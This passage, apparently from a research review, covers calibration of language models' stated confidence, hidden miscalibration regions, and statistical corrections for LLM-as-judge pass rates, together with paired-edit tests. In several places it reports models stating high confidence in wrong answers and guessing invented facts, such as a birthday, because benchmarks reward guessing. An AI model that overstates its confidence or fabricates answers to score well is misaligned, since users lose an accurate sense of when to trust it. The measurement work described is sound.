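The evidence for the ranking is weaker than the evidence for overconfidence. With only nine successes, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the AUROC of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. Some successes were also connected, since one line of argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

The 51-point gap may also be larger than it would be if someone else had chosen the problems. If a model's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, a list of problems with high estimates will contain a disproportionate share of overestimates. The list provides no evidence about problems to which the model would have given less than 50%. But Khaitan and colleagues also found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a full proof. Its one 90% forecast was for a problem that it reduced to a set of inequalities it could not prove.

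Models' forecasts were also too high for more ordinary work. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on terminal tasks, which are computer jobs, such as repairing software or configuring a server, that a model does by typing commands. Each model read the task descriptions and stated its chance of success on each task before acting. The paper compared these forecasts with actual success rates, using 32 attempts per task.

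| | Success rate, easier benchmark | Overconfidence | Success rate, harder benchmark | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. All three lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A system that used these forecasts to decide when to hand work to a stronger model would have left that task with Qwen3.5-9B.

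### Good averages that hide bad regions

The same pattern appears in an experiment that varied difficulty and kept the kind of question fixed. Michael and colleagues, who found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% across 11 models from 2024 and 2025, also asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die. The models also had to give the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supplied the true probabilities. At 1 year, the hardest version, the models gave 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%. At 20 years, they gave 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

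How overconfident a model looks depends partly on how hard the test is. A test with one of the hardest questions for every two of the easiest would have an average gap of about half a point, even though the models' confidence would be far from their accuracy on both kinds. The expected calibration error (ECE) would still show the problem, because the two kinds of question have different confidence levels.

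Results for newer models show why the breakdown matters. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on questions with supporting evidence. When the evidence was easy to find, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. Like triage model C's, its stated confidence gave users almost no way to spot its mistakes.

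Fable 5 was much better calibrated on average, with a mean confidence of about 92% and an accuracy of 89%. But on the 20 answers where its stated confidence was between 80% and 89%, the average confidence was 86.2% and only 13 answers (65%) were right. Twenty answers are too few for a firm estimate of the error at that level, but they suggest that good average calibration does not make every stated confidence reliable. Both companies have since released newer models, and these results may not hold for them.

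ECE can also miss calibration errors that cancel out at the same confidence level. Suppose a medical model states 80% confidence on 100 questions, 50 about anatomy and 50 about drug doses. It gets all the anatomy questions right and 30 of the dose questions. Its overall accuracy is 80% and its ECE is 0, but it is overconfident by 20 points on doses, where mistakes could do the most harm.

An evaluator who suspects a problem with doses can check them separately. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a way to look for such groups without naming them in advance. Their program learns to place questions on a map so that questions with similar confidence errors lie close together. It then estimates the gap at any point x from the questions around it:

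local gap(x) = Σ w_j (p_j − y_j) / Σ w_j

Here p_j and y_j are the confidence and the correctness label for answer j, and the weight w_j decreases as the distance between question j and x grows. A map that isolated every question would fit chance results rather than real patterns, so the method penalises isolated questions. The researchers measured its results on questions they had not used to build the map.

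They applied it to 12 models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration error in the worse of the two regions the program found (one overconfident, one underconfident) was at least 0.06 higher than the overall figure. In those 18, the worse region held 41% of the test questions on average. Standard corrections, which adjust all answers with the same confidence in the same way, often made calibration worse on questions where it had been good. The study used base models, which have not been further trained to act as chatbots, so the figures may not apply to the products people use.

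*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in a program that predicts whether an AI agent will succeed. After a correction for how common success was, the program's two outputs had overall calibration gaps of 0.017 and 0.042, but three combinations of target and output had gaps between 0.105 and 0.142.

The same model can also do well on one test of its confidence and badly on another. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of eight models on a 24-item test of whether confidence rose with correctness. On a separate set of 12 factual questions, it stated 100% confidence in eleven answers and 95% in the other, but the grader marked only 8 right. One of the four answers marked wrong was a correct list of Nobel laureates that included a middle initial missing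 from the answer key. The study was small and exploratory, but a system that referred questions to a human when the model's stated confidence fell below 80% would have referred none of those 12.

### Why training can harm calibration

In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Like the Brier score, this is a strictly proper scoring rule, so overstating a probability increases the expected loss.

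*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretrained models tend to be calibrated. Suppose we take all the texts to which a model gives a probability above some threshold, multiply those probabilities by a factor s, and then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If the model had given this group too much total probability, an s below 1 would reduce the loss, and if too little, an s above 1 would. The size of the slope of the loss at s = 1 equals the difference between the group's total probability under the model and its true share, so training that brings the slope close to zero also makes this difference small. This is a weaker property than a low ECE, because it concerns only one threshold.

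The next stage, post-training, turns the model into a useful assistant and often rewards something other than accurate probabilities. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gives a well-known example using multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched how often those options were correct. After reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers, the match was much worse.

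*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison by testing three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained further to imitate example answers, both trained with a proper loss, were fairly well calibrated. A third version was also trained on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better, using a method without a proper loss, and it was significantly miscalibrated. The explanation predicts this result, but we can't tell from one family of small models how large the effect is in others.

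Post-training does not always make calibration worse. In the lifespan test, the five reasoning models, which companies usually train with a great deal of reinforcement learning, had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. The two groups' guesses were almost equally good. The GPT-4 result concerned token probabilities, whereas the lifespan test used stated percentages. The effect of post-training on calibration probably depends on which signal the evaluator measures and what the training rewards.

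Outsiders can rarely check the calibration of commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense informally reviewed nine recent model reports and found no calibration results in any of them. The nine included reports on openly available models such as Llama 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, so commercial secrecy doesn't fully explain the omission. The two researchers argue that developers improve what they measure and mostly do not measure calibration. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column and peer reviewers to treat a missing calibration score like missing training settings.

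### Scoring "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues also blame the way benchmarks score answers. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Guessing is the best strategy on a benchmark that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, because a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its marking guide might still have rated an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer containing falsehoods.

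They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The 2-point penalty that Ghosh and colleagues used set the threshold at two thirds. A penalty of 3 points gives an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

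Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 70 questions and a 40% chance on each of another 30. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, its expected score is 78.5 points if it answers everything and 66.5 if it skips the 30 doubtful questions. With the penalty, each confident answer is worth 0.8 points on average and each doubtful one −1.4, so the expected score is 14 points if the model answers everything and 56 if it skips the doubtful questions.

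Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because adding a few special tests for made-up answers would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing. They also want the instructions to state the threshold, since the best policy for when to answer depends on it. An evaluator could then vary the threshold and check whether the model declines to answer more often as the penalty rises. They make their case against accuracy scoring again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

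The argument shows that accuracy scoring favours guessing, but not how much of models' overconfidence it causes. A direct test is to change the reward during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the idea that the incentive affects models' behaviour, although a training reward influences models more directly than a benchmark's scoring rule does.

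Under the rule, a wrong birthday counts the same as a wrong drug dose unless the evaluator sets different thresholds for them. The rule also works only if the model can tell its likely errors from its right answers. Otherwise, the model will skip the wrong questions.

Rewarding abstention addresses a problem that a calibration score does not measure. As *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out, a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects how it responds. For instance, if a perfectly calibrated model still gives answers when its stated confidence is 30%, 70% of those answers will be wrong.

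### From calibration to the target

Calibration can help predict how often a model will be right on new cases from the same population. If the model is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, it should do about as well at that confidence level on the new cases, regardless of how it produces its answers. A hospital could use this figure to plan how many answers its staff need to check.

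The prediction may fail for a subgroup, as with the drug doses, or when the population changes. The corrected forecasts of 5% and 23% for the conjectures are accurate, by construction, for the 87 problems on the list, but they depend on which problems the model chose, the tools it had and how long it worked. There is no reason to expect them to hold for exercises from an undergraduate textbook, where 5% would probably be far too low.

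Even in an unchanged population, calibration does not show that a model's answers depend on the target, because it compares confidence with correctness regardless of how the model reached its answer. Triage model B was perfectly calibrated although it used only the length of the options. The unknowable questions could produce the same result in a real benchmark. Suppose the options contain enough clues for a model to answer 45% of these questions correctly. If it reported 45% confidence instead of 25%, it would no longer be underconfident on them and its Brier score would improve, but it would have no more information about kiosks in Madrid.

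## Calibrating the grader against human judgement

Calibration also has an older meaning, from measurement. Before a laboratory relies on a set of scales, it weighs objects of known mass and records how far off the readings are. Calibrating a grader likewise means comparing its verdicts, not anyone's stated confidence, with human labels.

Calibrating the grader matters because its raw pass rate, the share of answers it marks right, depends on both the tested model's quality and the grader's own errors. A pass rate of 70% could come from a model that is right 70% of the time and a perfect grader, or from a model that is right 40% of the time and a grader that accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones.

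### Correcting the pass rate

A grader that marks answers right or wrong can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers that it marks right. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. If θ is the model's true accuracy, the raw pass rate p is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

where q₁θ comes from right answers and the rest from wrong answers that the grader accepted. Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

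θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

If a grader with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 passes 70% of a model's answers, the corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.667. At that rate, about 667 of 1,000 answers are right and 333 are wrong. The grader accepts about 600 of the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones, for a total of 700, which matches the 70% pass rate.

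The raw rate is 3 points too high here. This grader overrates any model that is right less than 75% of the time and underrates any model that is right more often than that. A model with a true accuracy of 20% would get a raw rate of 42%, and one with a true accuracy of 95% would get 87%, so a real gap of 75 points would appear as a gap of 45 points.

The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It equals the share of right answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. A grader that accepts everything has a J of 0, and no formula can correct its pass rate because that rate is 100% for every model.

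A grader can agree with the answer key often and still have a low J. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models mark one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers were correct 84% of the time. But GPT-5.5 had answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a grader that accepted every answer would have been correct nearly as often.

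### Two sources of sampling error

The evaluator has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set, a sample of answers with both human labels and the grader's verdicts. The corrected rate is therefore uncertain both because the test has a limited number of answers and because the calibration set does. With n test answers, and with m₁ right and m₀ wrong answers in the calibration set, its variance is approximately

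[p(1 − p)/n + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / J²

In the example above, suppose the test has 1,000 answers and the calibration set has 100 right and 100 wrong ones. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate is then about 0.57 to 0.76. An evaluator who ignored the grader's errors would report 0.67 to 0.73, which is much narrower but is centred on the wrong value. Most of the uncertainty comes from having just 200 human labels, so even an unlimited number of test answers would only reduce the margin of error from about 9.5 percentage points to 8.

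The correction is unstable when the grader is weak because it divides by J. With a J of 0.6, an error of 1 point in the raw rate moves the corrected rate by 1.7 points. If q₁ and q₀ are both 0.6, J is 0.2 and the same error moves the corrected rate by 5 points.

Lee and colleagues checked the method with simulated graders that had the error rates in the example. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. The usual 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels where the grader's errors cancelled out. The corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

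Lee and colleagues then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two answers from anonymous models. Here θ is the share of comparisons that a model wins. With 10% of the votes as a calibration set, the correction brought the average bias for six older models close to zero, but the intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide. The table gives the share of 100 random splits of the data in which they recovered the full ranking of the six models.

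| Grader | Votes used for calibration | Ranking correct, raw rates | Ranking correct, corrected rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already ranked the models almost correctly, so correcting them with a small calibration set added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias. The correction helped only when the calibration set was larger.

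### Could people just mark the answers?

An evaluator with a budget of 200 human labels could skip the grader and have people mark 200 random test answers instead. Lee and colleagues worked out when using the grader gives a more precise estimate, assuming that its verdicts are free and unlimited. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, the grader can do better only when both are above about 0.85. When both are 0.9, it does better only if the model's true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven LLM judges they assessed this way, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough on the Chatbot Arena comparisons, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

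Choi and colleagues' results from October 2026 are similarly discouraging. Each of their eight models marked the other seven. Of these 56 pairings, only 6 would have saved human labels on MMLU-Pro, and none would have on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Calibration would take about 70% as many labels as direct marking in the best case, GPT-5.5 marking Llama-3.1-8B, and four times as many with Claude Sonnet 5 marking GPT-5.5. These figures understate the work involved because they leave out finding enough wrong answers to estimate q₀. However, these were multiple-choice tests with an answer key in place of human markers, and a grader might save more on long answers that take an expert an hour to read.

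The tested model's confidence can also slightly reduce the number of labels needed, even if it is badly calibrated. Choi and colleagues sorted answers into bands by stated confidence, marked a random sample from each band and weighted each band's accuracy by the number of answers in it. With 200 labels for GPT-5.5, the typical error was 2.5 points if each band's share of the labels matched its share of the answers, but 4.6 points if every band got the same number of labels. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points.

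### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine a few human labels with many automatic verdicts is prediction-powered inference (PPI). The evaluator measures how far the grader's pass rate differs from the human one on the calibration set, and subtracts that difference from the pass rate on the test:

estimate = p_test − (p_cal − h_cal)

Here p_test and p_cal are the grader's pass rates on the test and calibration sets, and h_cal is the human pass rate on the calibration set. If the grader passes 70% of the test answers and 71% of the calibration answers, and people pass 67.5% of the calibration answers, the estimate is 66.5%.

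A refined version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

estimate = h_cal + λ(p_test − p_cal)

With λ = 1, the estimator is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The evaluator chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. For a poor grader, this value is close to 0, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. The estimator does not divide by J, so a weak grader does not make the estimate unstable.

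*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples even ordinary PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula, unless the grader is perfect. In the paper's simulations with q₁ and q₀ at 0.6, the formula's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The paper also tested both methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, with 10% of the votes as the calibration set. The 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with the formula.

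The calibration sets held only 41 to 49 human votes, which alone would give a standard interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. PPI++ limited the harm from weak graders, but there is little sign that those graders improved the estimates.

One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen formula is that the calibration set and the test can have different shares of right answers. The example grader's pass rate is 10 points too high when half the answers are right and 20 points too high when a quarter are. Suppose an evaluator calibrates it on old answers, a quarter of them right, and then tests a model that is right half the time. The raw rate is 0.60, and PPI subtracts 0.20 to give 0.40. The formula gives the correct 0.50, as long as q₁ and q₀ have not changed. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. An evaluator might therefore hope to calibrate the grader once and reuse the result for every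 new model.

### One calibration set for two models

That shortcut is safe only if the grader has the same error rates on every model's answers. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time, and the grader accepts 90% of the right answers from each. It rejects 70% of the first model's wrong answers but only 50% of the second's, because the second model's wrong answers are more persuasive.

| | First model | Second model |
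|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| q₁ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| q₀ | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Raw pass rate | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Corrected with the first model's q₀ | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Corrected with the model's own q₀ | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When the same error rates are used to correct two models' scores, the corrected difference between the models is the raw difference divided by J. The correction therefore enlarges any gap, whether it comes from the models or from the grader, and here it turns a false lead of 8 points into one of 13.

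Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, simulated this problem with a true gap of 5 points between two models. When the grader's J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw rates were. PPI++ stayed fairly accurate because it used a separate calibration set for each model.

Fiedler then compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro questions, with the answer key in place of human labels. The grader received each model's reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it led to the right option. The shared correction used error rates from Qwen's answers. The table gives estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

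| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Shared correction | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Separate corrections | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ with separate calibration | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen (95% interval 19 to 49), when Gemma was actually slightly better. The grader had rejected about 25% of Gemma's right answers but only 1% of Qwen's. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since a model can reach the right option by bad reasoning. Separate corrections avoided a confident error but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma higher but overstated its lead, and its interval just missed the true value.

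Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, all with confidence intervals. In biology, these figures clearly showed that sharing a calibration set was a problem. In maths, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still made one model look better when the two were almost tied. The check can therefore show that sharing is unsafe, but not that it is safe. It also requires labelled answers from both models, which cancels much of the saving from sharing.

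Such differences may be common. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge Claude Opus 4's contests and estimated the judge's specificity at 0.74 when the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 when it was Qwen3-235B, although each estimate came from fewer than 50 votes.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

All these corrections treat agreement with people as the goal. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that agreement shows only that a grader is reliable, not that it measures what it is meant to measure. Pita writes about coding in social science, the sorting of texts into categories such as "expresses moral concern about harm". Researchers increasingly use language models for this task, which is essentially the same as grading.

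A model can agree with human coders because both use the same shortcut and make the same mistakes. Pita cites a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were to each other. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the pair later exchanged contact details. Both had apparently taken negative words as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction. An evaluator who calibrated ChatGPT against those raters would have measured how far it shared their assumptions about attraction.

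Errors can also depend on who produced the text. In another study that Pita discusses, four language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 codes. For ten of the codes, the errors varied with the interviewee's characteristics. For instance, the errors on low educational ambition differed enough between refugees and hosts to create a pattern that was not in the interviews. A single pair of q₁ and q₀ values for the whole sample would not have corrected this.

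Pita's remedy, called grain calibration, is to split a concept into parts and check each one separately. For moral concern about harm, the model answers three yes-or-no questions about a text:

- Does it mention suffering or vulnerability?
- Is the welfare of a being that can suffer at stake, and not just a bad mood?
- Does the writer take a moral stance towards the suffering?

The model must quote the words that support each answer. A stated rule then combines the answers into a code. This rule is typically a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability), and the researcher fits its weights to human codes. A clinical report of an injury would meet the first two conditions but not the third. If the fitted rule gave the third question almost no weight, the researcher would know that the instrument was mostly detecting words about injury, even if its codes agreed closely with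 human codes. She would then rewrite the questions and fit the rule again. For medical advice, a grader could check whether an answer identifies the dangerous symptom and whether it says how soon to seek help.

One objection is that this only moves the judgement from the model to the researcher who chooses the parts. Pita replies that the results can expose a bad split, for example when two supposedly separate questions always get the same answer. That is an advantage over a single unexplained verdict. But the weights come from human codes, so coders who rely on a shortcut can distort them, and the model may also use shortcuts for the smaller questions. A quotation also doesn't prove that the quoted words produced the answer. To test that, the researcher would have to change the words and see whether the answer changed. Pita's paper contains no new data, so the case for the method is still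 theoretical.

### Human labels as a standard

Social scientists rarely ask Pita's question. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers from leading journals and found 27 that used language models to measure a social concept, in 50 separate tasks. The 27 papers reported no validation for 8 of the tasks. For 39, they reported comparing the model's output with some accepted measure, usually human labels. Most of the validated tasks had only one kind of check.

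The accepted measure was often weak. One comparison used labels for only 50 of 68,000 posts. For six tasks, the researchers did not report how well their human coders agreed, and others reported only low or moderate agreement. In 29 tasks, the prompt named a concept, such as "offensive", without defining it. If people and the model understand the word differently, their disagreements are not simply the model's errors. The survey covers early papers, published from 2023 to 2025, and practice may have improved since. Desai and colleagues recommend that researchers define the concept, train several annotators, measure their agreement with a statistic that allows for chance, and use more than one kind of evidence.

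The formulas above need one correct label per answer, and Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Even with careful labelling, when informed people disagree about which of two essays is better, there may be no single true rate to recover. Human biases in the labels also carry over into the correction. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which presents a way to reduce systematic bias in LLM judges, notes that its method inherits the limitations of the human preference labels it uses and may not protect groups missing from the calibration data.

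The most serious problem arises when people and the grader make the same mistake. Suppose a model gives 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, and 80 of the wrong answers are persuasive enough to fool both the human markers and the grader. In the calibration set, such answers will count as right answers that the grader correctly accepted. The corrected rate will approach 0.68 instead of 0.60, and more labels from the same people will make the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure. The evaluator would need a better standard, such as a computer-checked proof, a laboratory result or markers with more expertise and time. When the grader is a program that misreads the format of answers, however, it is usually better to fix the bug than to correct for it statistically.

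Human answers are a much better standard when the target is what people would say. Some researchers use language models to predict responses to surveys and experiments, and the model's estimate then needs calibrating against real respondents. Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, sets out a theory of when this can work. If responses have mean μ and variance v, and the model's estimate of the mean is e, the expected squared error in predicting one person's response is

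v + (μ − e)²

No method can reduce v, which reflects real differences between people. Yang shows that, under certain assumptions, (μ − e)² converges to a fixed squared bias as the training data grow. Because more data can leave this bias in place, researchers still have to collect some human responses to measure it. One assumption is that the training data represent the population under study, which is doubtful for a model trained largely on text from the internet.

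The theory also covers only averages. If half the respondents choose 1 on a five-point scale and half choose 5, an estimate of 3 is unbiased even though nobody chose it. Yang excludes safety-critical uses and new kinds of experiment with no counterpart in the training data.

Researchers therefore need to compare simulated and real answers on whichever measure they plan to use. The studies listed in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) compared measures such as average answers, differences between groups and the effects of changing a message, and a model could match people on one of these but not another. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes a cautious use. Models used demographic details to predict 189 people's answers to 16 questions about disaster preparedness, and the researchers compared these predictions with the real answers.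 They used the simulated answers only to improve the questionnaire and analysis plan, and excluded them from the final data.

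## Paired edits that show what an answer depends on

Even perfect grading measures only how often a model is right, not what its answers depend on. Triage model B scored 80 by picking the longer option, and more careful marking would not have revealed this. Paired edits can reveal it by testing for sensitivity (the answer changes after a target edit) and invariance (the answer stays the same after a baseline edit).

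A model can have either property without the other. Suppose an evaluator gives four models a two-option triage test. The target edits reverse the right answer, and the baseline edits are paraphrases.

| How the model answers | Answers that change after target edits | Answers that change after paraphrases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Switches whenever the text changes | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
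| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Follows the symptoms | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on the invariance test, and one that always changes it gets a perfect score on the sensitivity test. To distinguish either from a model that follows the symptoms, the evaluator must subtract the rate of changed answers after irrelevant edits from the rate after relevant edits. Youden's J can be used in a similar way to detect a grader that accepts everything. On a test with more than two options, the evaluator must also check that the new answer is correct.

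*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes how both failures occur in image classifiers. An overly sensitive classifier changes its label after a tiny alteration that leaves the subject unchanged, and an overly invariant one keeps its label when the subject has changed. The paper describes a tradeoff between the two, so correcting one can make the other worse.

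Training a model to ignore something carries the same risk. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) studies neural networks that solve problems about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The researchers trained networks on graphs with extra pieces attached that never changed the right answer. A network can do well in such training by responding less to anything attached, including pieces that do change the answer. For one type of network, answer-changing edits elsewhere in the graph did not reveal any loss of sensitivity. The paper therefore recommends testing with answer-changing edits of the same form as the edits used in training. By the same reasoning, if a developer trains a medical model to ignore patients' stories about their relatives, the sensitivity test should include a story that reveals a hereditary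 heart condition.

### Contrast sets and CheckList

Linguists have long compared words that differ in a single sound, such as "pat" and "bat", to find which sounds distinguish meanings in a language. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to test sets. Experts made small edits to existing items, usually ones that changed the right answer. In one item, a model has to decide whether a sentence about two dogs facing each other is true of a pair of photographs. Changing "two" to "three" makes the sentence false.

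An original item and its edited versions form a group, and a model is consistent on that group only if it gets every version right. On the photograph test, the model LXMERT scored 76.4% on the original items and 61.1% on the edited ones, but was consistent on only 30.1% of the groups.

Google's BERT, an early language model, did better at labelling film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly labelled 93.8% of the original reviews, 84.2% of the edited ones, and both versions in 77.8% of pairs. These figures imply that when BERT failed on a pair, it nearly always gave both reviews the same label. People did about equally well on the original reviews (94.3%) and the edited ones (93.9%), so the edits had not made the reviews harder to understand. Gardner and colleagues caution that contrast sets can reveal a model's errors but cannot confirm that it is right, because nobody can write every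 possible edit.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method of testing language programs that includes both kinds of edit. In some tests, programs had to rate tweets to airlines as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet about where an airline should fly ought not to change the rating, but Google's commercial program failed 20.8% of the tests that switched locations. The researchers also added phrases such as "You are lame" to the end of tweets, and a program failed if its rating became more positive by over 0.1. Google's program failed 34.6% of these tests.

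These tests do not need an answer key, because they only compare the two ratings. But a program that gave every tweet the same rating would pass both tests. The second test only requires that the rating not rise, so it can detect a change in the wrong direction but not a rating that fails to change. To detect that, the test would have to require the rating to fall.

### Edits that should change the diagnosis

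In medicine, an evaluator can test sensitivity by changing the evidence that decides between two diagnoses. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. They chose patients for whom two diseases were almost equally probable. A language model then replaced the findings that supported the correct disease with findings that supported the other, and left the rest of the case unchanged. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% acceptable.

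The main measure is the bias trap rate:

trap rate = (pairs where the model gets the original right and repeats that diagnosis after the edit) / (pairs where it gets the original right)

Among the 17 systems tested, leading models were accurate on the original cases but had high trap rates. GPT-5 overlooked the deciding symptoms altogether in more than 35% of its trap errors. *MamaBench* (2026) uses the same definition for cases in maternal and child health, under the name diagnostic fixation. Experts wrote each case individually and changed as few details as possible, such as a symptom, its severity or its timing.

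A low trap rate is less informative than a high one, because random guessing also produces a low rate. A model that picked one of the 49 diseases at random after every edit would repeat its first diagnosis only about 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of pairs in which the model gets both cases right, which would be very low for such a model.

A high trap rate has fewer possible explanations, because general instability makes a model change its answers, not keep them. A changed answer is harder to explain because instability may have caused it.

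### Every edit also changes the wording

Tests for bias usually look for changes that should not happen. For example, an evaluator swaps the gender in a patient's story, counts how many answers change, and attributes those changes to gender. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that the changes may not be due to gender. Swapping the gender also changes the wording of the prompt, and language models often respond to rewording that doesn't change the meaning.

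One example is a message from a 28-year-old ex-smoker whose arms sometimes hurt after sneezing. The patient's details begin "28F", so swapping the gender changes a single token. The matching paraphrase also changes one token, turning a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one. If the model changes its advice after the paraphrase too, the evaluator has little reason to attribute the first change to gender.

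In causal inference terms, each edit is a compound treatment, because it combines the change of interest with incidental changes in the text. The same change can also be expressed in many ways, which might have different effects. For example, an evaluator could change a patient's gender by swapping the pronouns or by adding a sentence that states it. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each target edit with a paraphrase, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo.

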